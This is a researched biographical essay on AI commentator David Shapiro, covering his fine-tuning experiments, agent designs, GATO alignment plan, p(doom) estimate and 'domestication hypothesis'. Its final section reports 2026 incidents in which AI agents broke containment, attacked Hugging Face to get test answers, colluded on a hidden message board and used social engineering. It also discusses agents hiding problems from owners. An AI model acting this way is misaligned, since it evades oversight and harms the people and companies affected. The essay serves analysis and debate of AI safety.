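# David Shapiro: from IT automation engineer to AI YouTuber and author

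## His IT career and first experiments with language models

David Shapiro is an American writer and YouTuber who covers artificial intelligence and how it may affect work and society. He previously worked as an IT infrastructure and automation engineer. People who follow AI know him mainly from his videos. He also writes a Substack newsletter, has self-published several books about designing AI agents, and now campaigns for "post-labor economics", his name for a set of proposals on how to distribute income and power when machines do most paid work. In *Systems Thinking*, a section of the newsletter, he calls himself an autodidact, and he came to AI through years of spare-time projects alongside a technical day job.

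Those projects came to center on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. By predicting repeatedly, they produce sentences, answers or computer code. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it on their own machine. GPT-3 was far larger and more capable, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's servers. Both models originally continued whatever text they received, so a user who wanted an answer had to write an opening (a prompt) that an answer would naturally follow.

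Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on chosen examples to change its behavior. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2*, researchers had a mid-sized GPT-2 write continuations of a text, asked people which of four was best, and trained the model to match their preferences. The researchers used this method to make its writing more positive or more physically descriptive, and considered 5,000 human samples a small number. Alignment, the problem that drew Shapiro to fine-tuning, means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit human values and intentions.

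### The engineering job

An infrastructure engineer maintains an organization's servers, storage, backups, and the software that its other software depends on. Much of this work now involves virtualization, which lets one physical machine behave like many separate ones. A "new server" may then be just some files and settings, which an engineer can create by typing commands. Automation engineers write scripts that issue those commands, so fifty servers can be created overnight without anyone doing it by hand. In a 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 317*), the host asked Shapiro how he had gone from annihilating jobs through automation to writing about the consequences.

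Shapiro described his IT work most fully in 2021, while he was still doing it. He called it systems engineering and said he worked with databases, servers, cloud services and automation every day. Some days he handled petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and on others he maintained data center hardware or repaired business applications that he valued at a million dollars an hour. He thought this gave him an unusual perspective on building an intelligent machine, because he was used to making large systems out of many parts that have to work together.

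Shapiro's employers included Cisco, the networking equipment maker. In August 2024, he wrote that the job there went from his favorite of all time to his "worst nightmare" and caused his first burnout. Three days later, he published a post on how a backup cleanup job had led him to AI research. Backup cleanup involves sorting through a great deal of data. In the post's subtitle, he credits project-based learning for his grounding in data and machine learning.

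Sources differ slightly on how long he did this kind of work. According to the author note in *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, which he published in July 2021, he had been a systems engineer for more than ten years, so he must have started by about 2011. A biography from The Jim Rutt Show, attached to a later episode than the 2025 interview, lists over 16 years in technology, four of them focused on AI. Counting back from 2025 puts the start around 2009, which roughly agrees with the author note. The four years focused on AI are harder to date. They would begin in 2021, the year of the book, but GPT-2 had come out two years earlier, and he kept his day job for nearly two more years.

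Biographies of Shapiro by other people add more praise than fact. *David Shapiro*, an unsigned profile on organism.earth, calls him "renowned" for managing petabyte-scale enterprise systems but gives no employer, project or date. Shapiro's own 2021 description also mentions petabytes, so the profile is probably repeating it rather than independently confirming it. It is entirely plausible that he worked in IT for a long time and at a serious scale, but there is little evidence besides his word for how good or how senior he was.

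### From hobby to GPT-2

Shapiro has given at least two accounts of how he started in AI. In a profile that the website beSpacific reposted, he says he has studied and tinkered with it "off and on" since 2009. In a more detailed account from 2021, he says he began in 2009 with deep neural networks, the family of programs that language models belong to, and evolutionary algorithms, which improve a solution by varying it at random and keeping what works. "A few years later", he took up TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, and entered competitions on Kaggle, a site where teams use machine learning to compete for prizes. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, so he took it up at least six years after he began. He never won anything on Kaggle but called it a critical learning experience.

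In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Shapiro gives a later starting point, saying that the release of GPT-2 inspired his turn away from IT and cloud automation. He says he saw at once that this was where things were going, and compares the experience to an earlier generation's first contact with the personal computer or the internet.

These accounts don't really contradict each other, since Shapiro could have played with neural networks for ten years before finding the one that made him want to change careers. But the difference affects how much weight to give those ten years. The promotional text for *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture* describes more than a decade of "working with deep neural networks" and hundreds of experiments. Shapiro's own account of the same period is more modest and more convincing. He called it dabbling, experimenting and tinkering, and his profile on OpenAI's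 community forum read "Systems Engineer by trade, AI researcher by night".

His reasons have also changed, or at least their order has. In 2021, he said his main motivation was to build an intelligent companion that supplies the right information at the right moment, like JARVIS in the *Iron Man* films or the ship's computer in *Star Trek*. He was already thinking about safety and gave a good part of his book that year to it, but he wrote as an enthusiast who had a safety plan. In 2025, he described a more worried start, telling Rutt that he had gone into alignment because he believed AI would inevitably kill everyone unless enough smart people worked on preventing it. He now calls that belief naive.

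### Training a model to care about suffering

Shapiro started by fine-tuning GPT-2 and moved on to GPT-3. He often brings up the GPT-2 experiments when he explains his work. They appear in the episode notes for his interview with Julia McCoy about alignment and "benevolent machines" on the podcast Humanity Unchained, and they open his November 2024 essay "Understanding the Artificial Mind". According to Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*, a reader's set of summaries of his newsletter, the essay moves from the GPT-2 work to an argument that models like Anthropic's Claude have their own form of consciousness.

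His work with GPT-3 is better documented because he discussed it on OpenAI's forum as he went along. At first he chained prompts together into a chatbot, without fine-tuning, until he found tasks that were too arcane, specific or complex for GPT-3. In *Five rules for finetuning from my experience, observations, and consulting*, a forum post, Shapiro admits that the chatbot worked only some of the time and "often blew up spectacularly", which is why he did not release all of its code. Fine-tuning solved some of these problems. It also let him work on alignment directly, by training a model to judge situations against a fixed set of goals.

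The three goals were to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. Shapiro called them Core Objective Functions at the time and later renamed them the heuristic imperatives. According to the project's page, *Core Objective Functions*, each training input is a text about some situation, such as a chat, a Reddit post, a news article or a medical note, followed by one of the goals. The trained model then responds to the situation in light of that goal.

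In another forum post, *Implementing Core Objective Functions for safe, benevolent, and trustworthy AGI*, Shapiro explained that a developer would feed this model's output into a chatbot's "internal thoughts", the running notes that the chatbot uses to write its replies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a person can.) The model was not meant to talk to users itself. If a user said he wanted to build a weapon, for example, the fine-tuned model would generate an objection, which would be added to the notes for the chatbot to take into account in its reply.

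Shapiro reported "early success" and recorded a demonstration on video, but said the dataset was limited and needed a lot of help. Yet the project's description, which he linked in the same post, presents the three goals as the solution to the control problem, the question of how people can keep a very capable AI system in check. A demonstration can show that a model objects to weapons when someone asks about them, but not how often it objects when it should, or what it does when reducing suffering conflicts with increasing prosperity. The design also doesn't force the chatbot to act on an objection, which it receives only as more text to read.

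*Five rules* is more self-critical. Shapiro wrote that GPT-3 understood the three goals well enough from a plain prompt, since they consist of ordinary words. But when he tried to write a fine-tuning dataset for them, he froze, then fiddled with it for months without getting great results. He blamed the assignment. "Make a dataset that can serve as a moral center for AGI" is vague, and nobody can write good examples of something they can't specify. With fine-tuning, the difficulty of alignment moves into the examples, because someone still has to decide what good behavior looks like in each case. This is probably the most useful finding of the whole effort, and it applies well beyond his project.

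### What he concluded about fine-tuning

By then, he said, he had consulted with dozens of teams around the world on GPT-3, and much of his advice was to put off fine-tuning. A good prompt takes minutes to write and needs no data, while fine-tuning, he estimated, needs at least 200 examples. Teams often found while collecting them that they didn't know what they wanted. He recommended fine-tuning for narrow tasks that need the same kind of answer every time, and warned that it would make the model more consistent but less creative, "more like a broken record". Another forum user replied that turning up the randomness setting restores some variety but makes the output very wild.

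He also thought that people with a feel for language, such as writers, librarians and psychologists, learned to use GPT-3 faster than programmers did. For example, he argued that "translate this into simpler language" and "summarize" may look like the same request to a computer scientist, but GPT-3 responds to them differently. His advice to exhaust prompting first was sound, and sensible developers give it today. His advice to start from the assumption that GPT-3 is smarter than you went too far, given that the model kept breaking his own chatbot. He mostly meant that it had more knowledge than any single person and could write in nearly any field.

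Shapiro's old job proved useful for fine-tuning. In a reply that is evidently his (the next poster thanks him by username) in the forum thread *Hi all, I’d like to work on more end-to-end fine-tuning tutorials*, he calls data preparation a specialty. He had scraped and cleaned text for GPT-2, for the search software Solr and then for fine-tuning. He also describes fine-tuning as perhaps one of the most critical steps toward AGI, because it lets a neural network keep learning as the larger system around it gains experience.

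When he lacked examples, he could have GPT-3 write them. Developers call such examples synthetic data. In *Can I fine-tune GPT-3 for tweet generation for use as synthetic data?*, another thread in which he seems to be the one answering, he says he has done this quite a few times, once for pay. He was still experimenting with fine-tuning the week before his second book, *Benevolent by Design*, came out, when he announced a new video about it in *Latest video about finetuning and Core Objective Functions is up!*. Synthetic data saves a lot of typing, but it poses a problem for a project about values. A model trained on GPT-3's examples of reducing suffering learns GPT-3's version of what that means, unless a person checks and corrects the examples.

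A forum user named Juan replied to that announcement to thank Shapiro, saying his help had finally got him to a working fine-tuned model. Juan's case illustrates the warnings in *Five rules*. He had trained GPT-3 on text by field service technicians, hoping for an assistant that could help them, but the resulting model wrote just like a technician and was no use to them.

### Leaving the day job

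For several years, Shapiro worked on AI while holding a day job. When he appeared on Multimodal, a podcast about GPT-3 and related models, to discuss prompts, fine-tuning and his first book, the host still introduced him as an author and IT professional who posted a lot on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and his YouTube channel gained a much larger audience in the months that followed. According to his profile on beSpacific, he quit his day job in early 2023 to work on AI full time. When he wrote that profile, he had three books, all free to read online, and was building a startup he described only as "stealth".

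## Self-published books and open designs for AI agents

Shapiro self-published three books about AI in 2021 and 2022, while he still had his day job. All three are about cognitive architecture, the design of an agent from parts such as memory, planning and action, using a language model for the reasoning. He sold cheap paperbacks through Barnes & Noble Press, gave the text away online, and announced each book on OpenAI's forum.

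The first book, *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, is dated July 14, 2021. It had 220 pages and cost $7.95. Shapiro, using the forum username daveshapautomator, announced its release on August 5 in the thread *Coming Soon* (2021). A reader replied in *Now Available* that he couldn't order it to Europe, so Shapiro put free EPUB and PDF files on his site. His profile on beSpacific later directed readers to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for all three books.

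*Benevolent by Design* followed on February 26, 2022. Barnes & Noble lists it at 170 pages and $7. Shapiro then began releasing it chapter by chapter as an audiobook on YouTube, as he told the forum in *[BOOK] Benevolent By Design is NOW AVAILABLE*. The third book, *Symphony of Thought: Orchestrating Artificial Cognition*, also dates from 2022. In *[BOOK] Symphony of Thought*, he said it argues for autonomous machines, then discusses at length the software they would need to plan and correct themselves.

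The marketing for the first book and his forum posts about it don't match. The blurb for Shapiro's book opens by announcing that AGI has arrived. On the forum he called the design a prototype and listed things it couldn't do yet. One was "gating", his word for holding an action back until the right moment or dropping it altogether. (His example is a joke that occurs to you at a party and that this particular crowd won't like.)

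The design has two loops. A member of the AI Dreams forum, who described the book that November, explained that the outer loop takes in events from the environment, while the inner loop, a kind of stream of thought, works over those events and its own earlier conclusions. Shapiro considered his research code a "HOT MESS", so he wrote a cleaner demonstration and released it under the MIT license, which lets anyone reuse it. It ran on Curie, a GPT-3 model that cost a tenth as much as the largest one, and he warned that Curie was too dumb to perform well. He also avoided OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, partly so that the design would run on other companies' models, and he made the same decision in his later designs.

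### A machine that needs no leash

In *Benevolent by Design*, Shapiro argues that machines, which already beat people at chess and much else, will soon beat them at strategy, invention and science. He says nations are racing to build such a machine first. Because it would be smarter than the people guarding it, they should assume that it will eventually get past any constraint they put on it. After that, its behavior depends on what it wants. Shapiro concludes that people should build a machine that wants to hold itself to moral principles and keeps correcting itself indefinitely. "The best dog is the one who needs no leash," he writes. He exempts ordinary tools such as microwaves, since nobody wants to debate ethics with them.

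The first half of this is a familiar worry in AI safety, and it does give a good reason to care about a machine's values. But it doesn't make control useless, because controls that will fail in ten years still give people ten years to find out whether the machine is dangerous. Shapiro also warns that humanity gets "only one shot at this", which is a problem for his own solution, because values that nobody could test beforehand would have to be right the first time. He nevertheless told readers that he believed he already had the answer, which the subtitle describes as *Six words to safeguard humanity*.

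### Three goals in tension

The six words are the heuristic imperatives, or rules of thumb, from his fine-tuning experiments: reduce suffering, increase prosperity, increase understanding. In the full version, each ends with "in the universe". GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives*, a page from a later project of his, defines suffering to include the pain and distress of all sentient beings, including animals. It defines prosperity as flourishing for all life forms as well as economic growth, and understanding as knowledge, wisdom and better decisions. An AI system is meant to pursue all three at once and balance them, as people balance their own needs.

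None of the three ranks above the others. Shapiro, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* that they chose "reduce" and "increase" over "minimize" and "maximize" to leave room for trade-offs. A single goal without limits can end very badly. They cite the usual example, the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which therefore turns everything it can reach into them.

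Suppose a hospital gives an agent only the first imperative and asks it how to treat a man in severe chronic pain. Keeping him unconscious for the rest of his life would fully satisfy it, since he would never hurt again. The second imperative counts against this because he couldn't work, eat with his family or enjoy anything. So does the third, because he would learn nothing more and his doctors would lose the reports they need to find the cause of his pain. Given all three imperatives, the agent should recommend a treatment that leaves some pain but keeps him awake, and the doctors should keep looking for the cause.

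The imperatives rule out an absurd answer to how much pain an agent should leave, but they give no way to weigh the goals against each other in the cases people disagree about. Two models could weigh them quite differently and both comply. It's also hard to tell from outside whether a model has adopted the goals or has only learned to write as though it had. Recommending the right painkiller in a test shows that an agent can produce the answer the testers want, but it's weak evidence of what the agent would do once nobody could stop it.

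Shapiro and his co-authors answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that language models interpret ordinary moral words well, while rigid rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics fail to guide a truly autonomous agent. A designer can add detail with a human rights document and a mission statement. In response to doubts about whether a model really holds the goals, the GATO Framework project proposes "axiomatic alignment" on its website. Developers would train models on so many varied examples that the models treat the imperatives as basic truths and don't drift from them later. The project expects this variety to also help against mesa-optimization, in which a model ends up pursuing a different goal from the one its developers trained it for.

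The second reply is a plan for instilling the goals, but it includes no test of whether the plan worked. Shapiro and colleagues even give a reason to doubt such a plan in the 2023 paper, where they warn that building principles into a model through training can itself lead to mesa-optimization. They prefer a plain text that people can read and many models can consult. They also recommend having several models judge together, so that one model's flaws matter less. I think the plain text is the better idea because anyone can inspect it, but inspection only shows what the designers wrote, and the objection was about what the model does with it.

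This matters more because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a secondary framework in the design, and the three imperatives override it. The co-authors ranked it lower partly because they think that putting human needs above nature's sets people against nature. If a model interprets "reduce suffering in the universe" strangely, the Declaration cannot override that interpretation.

### The ACE framework

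The same paper, from October 2023, contains Shapiro's most formal agent design. He wrote it with Wangfan Li, Manuel Delaflor and Carlos Toxtli, and it lists all four at Clemson University's Human-AI Empowerment Lab. It gives no position for Shapiro there, so the affiliation shows little more than that he worked with the lab on this paper.

ACE stands for Autonomous Cognitive Entity, an agent built as a stack of six layers. The idea came from the OSI model of computer networking, which Shapiro would have known well from his years in IT. OSI has seven layers, from signals in a cable at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. Each layer uses the one below without depending on how it works, so an office can swap its cables for wifi without rewriting its email program. ACE keeps this separation, but each layer also controls the one beneath it, and the top layer can change any of the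 others.

| Layer | What it does | What it passes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aspirational | Holds the agent's principles and mission in plain text and checks its conduct against them | Missions and moral judgments |
| 2. Global Strategy | Fits the mission to the agent's surroundings | Strategic documents |
| 3. Agent Model | Tracks the agent's condition, abilities, limits and memories | The strategy, adjusted to what the agent can do |
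| 4. Executive Function | Plans tasks, resources and risks | A project roadmap |
| 5. Cognitive Control | Chooses the next task and when to switch | One task at a time |
| 6. Task Prosecution | Carries out the task | Actions in the outside world |

The paper's example is a household robot named Jeeves. Its Aspirational Layer holds the three imperatives, the human rights declaration and a mission to serve its owner's family obediently. The mission gives way to the imperatives, so Jeeves would politely decline an order that conflicted with them. Nothing at this level mentions housework. Global Strategy brings in the house itself: it registers growing clutter and the family's annoyance, and sets tidying as a goal. The Agent Model adds data on Jeeves's own body, such as its reach, strength and battery level. (Jeeves can wash dishes but lacks the dexterity to repair wiring.)

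Executive Function then turns the goal into a cleaning routine that starts with the most important areas. Cognitive Control orders the jobs by how bad the mess is, where the family is and when Jeeves needs to recharge. It passes one job, perhaps vacuuming the living room, and a definition of success and failure to Task Prosecution, which runs the motors.

If the vacuuming fails, Task Prosecution sends a failure signal back up to Cognitive Control, which can try again or switch to another job. Cognitive Control also tracks the ratio of successes to failures, a function the co-authors call frustration, and a run of failures triggers a new approach. A moral dilemma should go to the top layer. The co-authors compare this to a person leaving dinner to rescue a kitten from a predator.

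The filter on these reports is a weak point. Lower layers pass up only significant information, so the layer that handles ethics depends partly on the others to detect ethical problems. The top layer can also read the traffic between layers, but then it has to pick out the message that matters.

The co-authors acknowledge that nobody had built the full system when the paper came out. Jeeves is a thought experiment, and so is their other example, a character in the video game *The Sims 4* whose mission is to have a large, loving family. They propose many tests, including Atari games, simulated homes, deliberate attacks and user surveys, but report no results from them. They mention experiments on the wording of the imperatives but give no data. In their own comparison of ACE with two other agent designs, ACE comes out ahead on every layer, but they organized the comparison around ACE's categories.

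The paper reports no measurements. It is a blueprint and is mostly presented as one, but it also claims that the layering ensures an agent "always abides by its highest principles". The design can't ensure this, because its layers rely on language models that may misread the principles.

The paper cites Constitutional AI, another approach based on written principles, which Anthropic published in December 2022. In this method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers against a list of principles, then trains on the results. *Benevolent by Design* came out ten months earlier, so Shapiro was early to the general idea, but Anthropic had tested its version on working models.

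### GATO in 2023 and 2026

Agent design is only one part of GATO, the Global Alignment Taxonomy Omnibus, which Shapiro had launched in a video a few months before the ACE paper. He offered it as a plan that anyone could join, as an alternative to calls for a moratorium on AI. The plan, which his community called a seven-layer burrito, has three technical layers followed by four political ones. The technical layers are to align individual models, build them into well-designed agents, and connect those agents in decentralized networks that can shut out misaligned ones. In the political layers, companies adopt the scheme, governments write it into regulation, an international body modeled on the physics laboratory CERN funds research, and a public campaign builds global consensus.

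For the first layer, he proposed reinforcement learning with heuristic imperatives. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Shapiro argued that these ratings reflect what humans want, whereas his imperatives were meant to address what all life needs. But someone still has to decide which answers serve all life, and that same difficulty had stalled his own dataset.

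*Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI* (2023) called GATO the best-thought-through set of proposals the blogger, who had worked on local, national and international policy, had come across. The blogger also found it overly optimistic and thought its layers got shakier further down the list. They pointed out that UN climate conferences have repeatedly failed to reach this kind of agreement, and that AI might allow much less time.

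Shapiro returned to GATO in a February 2026 video about Moltbook, a site like Reddit for AI agents. Video Highlight's *Moltbook*, an outside summary of the video, covers only the technical part of GATO, namely model, agent and network alignment. Shapiro now considered it "literally impossible" to solve alignment at the model level. An agent may switch between models according to price and availability, so nobody can rely on the values of any one model. This shows that aligning one model isn't enough, but not that solving alignment at the model level is impossible.

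He put the three imperatives at the agent level instead, in a document that the agent consults or in a supervisory module that checks its actions and intervenes. According to the summary, one such module, ethos, won a hackathon. Ethos resembles his old fine-tuned model that generated objections for a chatbot, except that the chatbot could ignore the objections.

For networks, Shapiro used standard tools from his former work in IT automation. Role-based access control gives each account only the permissions its job requires, and multi-factor authentication makes it harder to impersonate someone. Combined with a record of each agent's reputation, these tools constrain agents whatever their values are, because an agent has to behave well to keep its access. This is the most convincing part of the 2026 version, because an administrator can check an account's permissions far more easily than a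 model's beliefs.

He still supported the imperatives. Personal Learnings summarizes an essay from the same month in which he argues that most future agents will never deal with a human, so they need the three values, held in tension, from the start. Later that month he published his "domestication hypothesis", which compares AI to wolves becoming dogs. He argues that people keep choosing the systems that are useful, cheap and fast, and that this selection makes AI serve human needs without anyone having to solve the control problem. In 2022 he had thought that humanity would get one chance to design an AI that needed no external control, but by 2026 he expected the market to produce it.

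## The YouTube channel, the Substack and his break with the AI safety movement

Shapiro writes in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, a Substack post from April 2025, that he joined the AI safety movement a couple of years before ChatGPT and that AI safety was "the entire reason" he started his YouTube channel. He spends the rest of the post explaining why he left the movement. He kept the channel, which he says had more than 170,000 subscribers by then.

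### From demonstrations to commentary

His early videos were largely for people building things with GPT-3. He would demonstrate a fine-tuned model or explain part of an agent design. A much larger audience arrived after ChatGPT. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that people mostly wanted to know whether they would lose their jobs to AI, how their families would cope, and what he planned to do about it. Some of the people asking were angry with him. His videos moved toward AI news and forecasts, and then toward society in general.

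His newsletter covered a wider range of subjects. In July 2024, Shapiro announced that his mission was now to "fix the world by creating 100 million new systems thinkers" within ten years. Over the next few months he wrote about his personal productivity rule, the staff leaving OpenAI, solar power, and what Donald Trump and Taylor Swift have in common. The newsletter had a section on psychedelics and one on artificial intelligence.

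Shapiro earns money from his work in several ways. His Substack has free and paid subscriptions, and in June 2025 he addressed a post about new AI jobs to his "beloved paying subs". He also runs a paid community called New Era Pathfinders. By September 2026, he was using a video, *Post-labor Economics explained in 10 minutes*, to promote Amazon pre-orders of his next book.

In March 2025, he published "If you're angry and scared it's your own fault". He had deliberately posted gloomy pieces alongside thoughtful ones that offered solutions, and the gloomy ones did far better. He took this as proof of negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than good, and of poor media literacy among his readers.

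This is weak as an experiment. He chose the topics and wrote the headlines himself, so the gloomy posts may simply have been better. Recommendation software also affects who sees what, and people who follow an AI commentator may be more worried about AI than most. The result shows what Shapiro had an incentive to write, but not why other people write gloomy things or whether those things are true.

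The likes on his Substack a few months later don't show the same pattern. In early August 2025, the most popular of Shapiro's posts from that summer, with 61 likes, was a cheerful overview that promised to liberate humanity from the drudgery of wage labor. A post about becoming a "useless eater" had 23, and the installment of his economics series that he introduced as "the darkest hour" had 9, tied for last. These counts give little support to a simple rule that frightening posts are more popular, although likes measure approval more than attention, and a frightening post could still have had more readers.

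### Why he left AI safety

Shapiro has given two rather different explanations for leaving. The one he gave Rutt in 2025 is mostly about his own usefulness. He said that the field had filled up with people who had no education or experience in AI, and that universities, leading labs and governments now took the subject seriously enough that he had nothing more to contribute. He then spent about a year working out what to do next. (His complaint about credentials is a little awkward coming from a self-described autodidact, although he had at least trained models.)

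The April 2025 post is much angrier. Shapiro says he asked people in AI safety for data, models or anything else that supported their premises, and "they had nothing". He says they "ganged up on and bullied" him when he told them a pause in AI research was geopolitically impossible. He calls the movement a cultish status game and admits that he played it too. He writes that going viral for saying AI might kill everyone was intoxicating and made him more famous.

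Both explanations can be true, but leaving because capable institutions had taken over the work implies that it was worth doing. If nobody had any evidence of danger, it's less clear what those institutions are working on. He tries to connect the two explanations by treating the labs' published safety research as evidence that alignment is going well. Some of that research reports models behaving badly, but he dismisses those results as artificial experiments.

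As part of his case, he cites his own experiments, writing that he took the risk seriously enough to test alignment himself and "found that it was not difficult to give AI any values I wanted". That doesn't match his account on OpenAI's forum of months of trouble with the dataset for his three goals. He may have had more success later, but the April post gives no details of it.

His main target in that post was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI could take over by 2027. Shapiro argued that it rested on the assumptions that faster AI is more dangerous, that alignment is very hard, and that people can predict how a technology will fail before it is invented. His objection to the last assumption is his strongest, because nobody knows what a superintelligence would look like, but that also makes it hard to be confident that one would be safe. As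 evidence of safety, he cited responses from Claude and ChatGPT that they care about human life, which is what you'd expect from models trained to give that kind of answer.

He also wrote that the six-month pause that an open letter had called for in March 2023 had failed to happen and "nothing bad happened either". Two uneventful years are some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but much weaker evidence about systems that nobody had built yet, which most of the argument was about.

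By then he had been calling himself an accelerationist for months. "The Case for Accelerationism", from August 19, 2024, argued for putting as many human work hours as possible into AI research each day. He reasoned that a pause could not work because China would not stop building its capacity and the United States would not give up its lead. He also made the moral argument that AI could relieve suffering and help the world avoid climate tipping points.

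The practical argument is stronger, since a pause that only careful countries observe might make things worse. But even if a full pause is impossible, it doesn't follow that everyone should go as fast as they can. Shapiro seems to have seen this. Less than three weeks later, in "If, When, and How to Pause AI", he listed developments that would justify a pause, including AI that designs bioweapons, and suggested treaties modeled on the one for outer space.

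### A 12.70% chance of doom

Two days after declaring his support for acceleration, Shapiro published *My P(DOOM) is now 12.70%*, in which he estimated p(doom), the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He writes that his estimate used to be around 30%. It fell to 12.70% when he tried to make the strongest case for doom.

He split the disaster into four necessary conditions. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine that thinks far better and faster than people, has to arrive within ten years. It has to be "agentic", by which he means that it pursues its own goals instead of the ones people give it. People have to be unable to control it, and it has to be hostile to them. He polled his audience on each condition, turned the answers into weighted averages, and multiplied them together. At the end he did the same with his own guesses.

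| Condition | Audience | Shapiro |
|---|---|---|
| ASI arrives within ten years | 65% | 40% |
| It pursues its own goals | 70.25% | 20% |
| People can't control it | 68.25% | 80% |
| It is hostile to humans | 40.75% | 30% |
| All four together | 12.70% | 1.92% |

The arithmetic is right: 0.65 × 0.7025 × 0.6825 × 0.4075 = 0.1270, and 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.0192. He adopted the audience's result as his official figure because he trusted the crowd more than himself. He acknowledged the method's faults, once calling them "fatal flaws", and hoped a university would do it properly.

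When Shapiro had asked his audience directly whether AI would kill everyone, the average answer was 37.5%, about three times as high. He concluded that an emotional gut check exaggerates the risk and that breaking the question into steps corrects it. But the gap could also arise without emotion or inconsistency, if the viewers who worry about one condition also worry about the others. Suppose half of his viewers are certain that all four conditions will hold, and the other half are certain that none will. Each poll then averages 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%, even though the average p(doom) is 50%.

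To multiply correctly, you need the chance of each condition given that the earlier ones hold. Shapiro did this for at least one of his guesses, putting loss of control at 80% on the assumption that a superintelligence arrives quickly and is fully agentic. His low total therefore depends heavily on his view that agency is unlikely. If you replace his 20% for agency with the audience's 70.25% and keep his other figures, the total rises from 1.92% to 6.7%.

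The conditions also leave out some ways AI could cause extinction. He assumed that a superintelligence would reason too well to kill people by accident, so extinction would have to be deliberate. Eight months later, in the April 2025 post, he wrote that if AI is merely indifferent to humans, "we're probably still dead", and compared us to ants. On that view, the last condition has to include indifference, which raises its probability. The probabilities of the first three conditions multiply to 31%, so the audience's total would be between 12.7% and 31%.

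Shapiro's formula also assigns zero risk to a superintelligence that arrives after its deadline, in 2035 for example. He reasons that a later machine would probably use methods nobody understands yet, so we can't say much about it. But that is a reason to leave the later risk unestimated rather than set it to zero.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, questions the use of a single number. It gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one of them with a star. The chance of rolling a star is 1/3 if you go by the sides you've seen, 1/6 if you count only the star you know about, and up to 4/6 if the hidden sides could all have stars. All three answers are reasonable, and they differ because you don't know what is on the hidden sides. Shapiro's post contains 1.92%, 12.70% and 37.5%, and that range is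 more informative than the figure in his headline.

Even if you accept the headline figure of 12.70%, it is more than double the target he had published two days earlier. He wrote then that a risk above one in three was unacceptable and that he would like to see it below 5%.

The post also contains one of his few forecasts with a date, a 40% chance that superintelligence would arrive by about 2034. He expected delays and saw "dramatically diminishing returns in the current paradigm", meaning that the existing way of building AI was producing smaller and smaller improvements. It is too early to judge the forecast, but the claim of diminishing returns has held up poorly. Less than two years later, AI agents were capable of attacking a company's network on their own. He presented his April 2025 essay "ASI Could (and Should) Take Over the Government by 2027" as an optimistic thought experiment,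 not a forecast. It came out six days after he had called the *AI 2027* scenario science fiction.

### The domestication hypothesis

By 2026, Shapiro had a theory of why the danger would never arrive. In *The "Domestication Hypothesis" of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to a wolf. Further training, customer cancellations and government contracts then domesticate it. He argues that people created dogs without designing them, by continuing to feed the animals that were useful and pleasant and didn't bite.

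He names four pressures on AI: usefulness, value for money, speed, and a quality he calls "wants to be used". A model with this quality stays engaged and doesn't lecture the user halfway through a job. He says individuals, businesses, armed forces and governments each want something slightly different and so produce different breeds, but they all select for an AI that is oriented toward people.

Shapiro gives two main reasons why such an AI would not break free. The first is that human choices shape every one of the thousands of model generations between current systems and any superintelligence, so there is no single moment of escape. The second is that there are competing lines of AI that keep each other in check, rather than a single AI that could escape. He writes that agents that delete files, leak private information or lose money are "being selected out right now".

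A philosophy paper, *The Selfish Machine*, makes the argument more carefully. It says that even a ruthless market need not produce selfish machines, because people choose AI systems with foresight and can select for docility. But it warns that this would stop working if superintelligent AIs went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision, and that they could then be a grave danger. Shapiro assumes that humans will always do the selecting, but people worried about control want him to prove it.

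He insists he is describing "a mechanism that is already running", so the events of the following summer are a fair way to test his claim. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, as the AI Safety Newsletter reported. According to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the attack was an attempt to find the answers to a test. The agents had been on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them, and OpenAI's agents had been colluding on a hidden message board since early May. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot also reported AIs breaking containment.

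These models were still in internal testing and customers had never used them, so the market had no chance to select against this behavior before it caused harm. Competition between model lines didn't prevent it either, since four companies had the same kind of trouble. The apparent motive also doesn't fit the categories in Shapiro's p(doom) estimate. He had written that, apart from malicious users, there is "very little to worry about" from a machine that pursues only the goals people give it, but agents don't need any grand goals of their own to break into another company in order to do well on a test.

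Some of the pressures he welcomes may make things worse. He says a good agent should work like a heating and cooling system, silently and without asking permission for every adjustment. But owners often learn what an agent is about to do from its requests for permission. Customers can choose only on the basis of what they notice, so an agent that hides a problem may look better to them than one that reports it.

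Shapiro's dislike of refusals is also hard to reconcile with his July 2024 statement that bioweapons, not rogue AI, were the greatest existential risk. A model that always "wants to be used" is a poor defense against someone who wants help making a bioweapon.

The incidents don't show that AI has gone feral. FAI's *On the Loose* points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure, so they ran on the company's own computers throughout. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three of the incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk. In one of them, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people) during a cybersecurity test that the UK government's AI institute had permitted.

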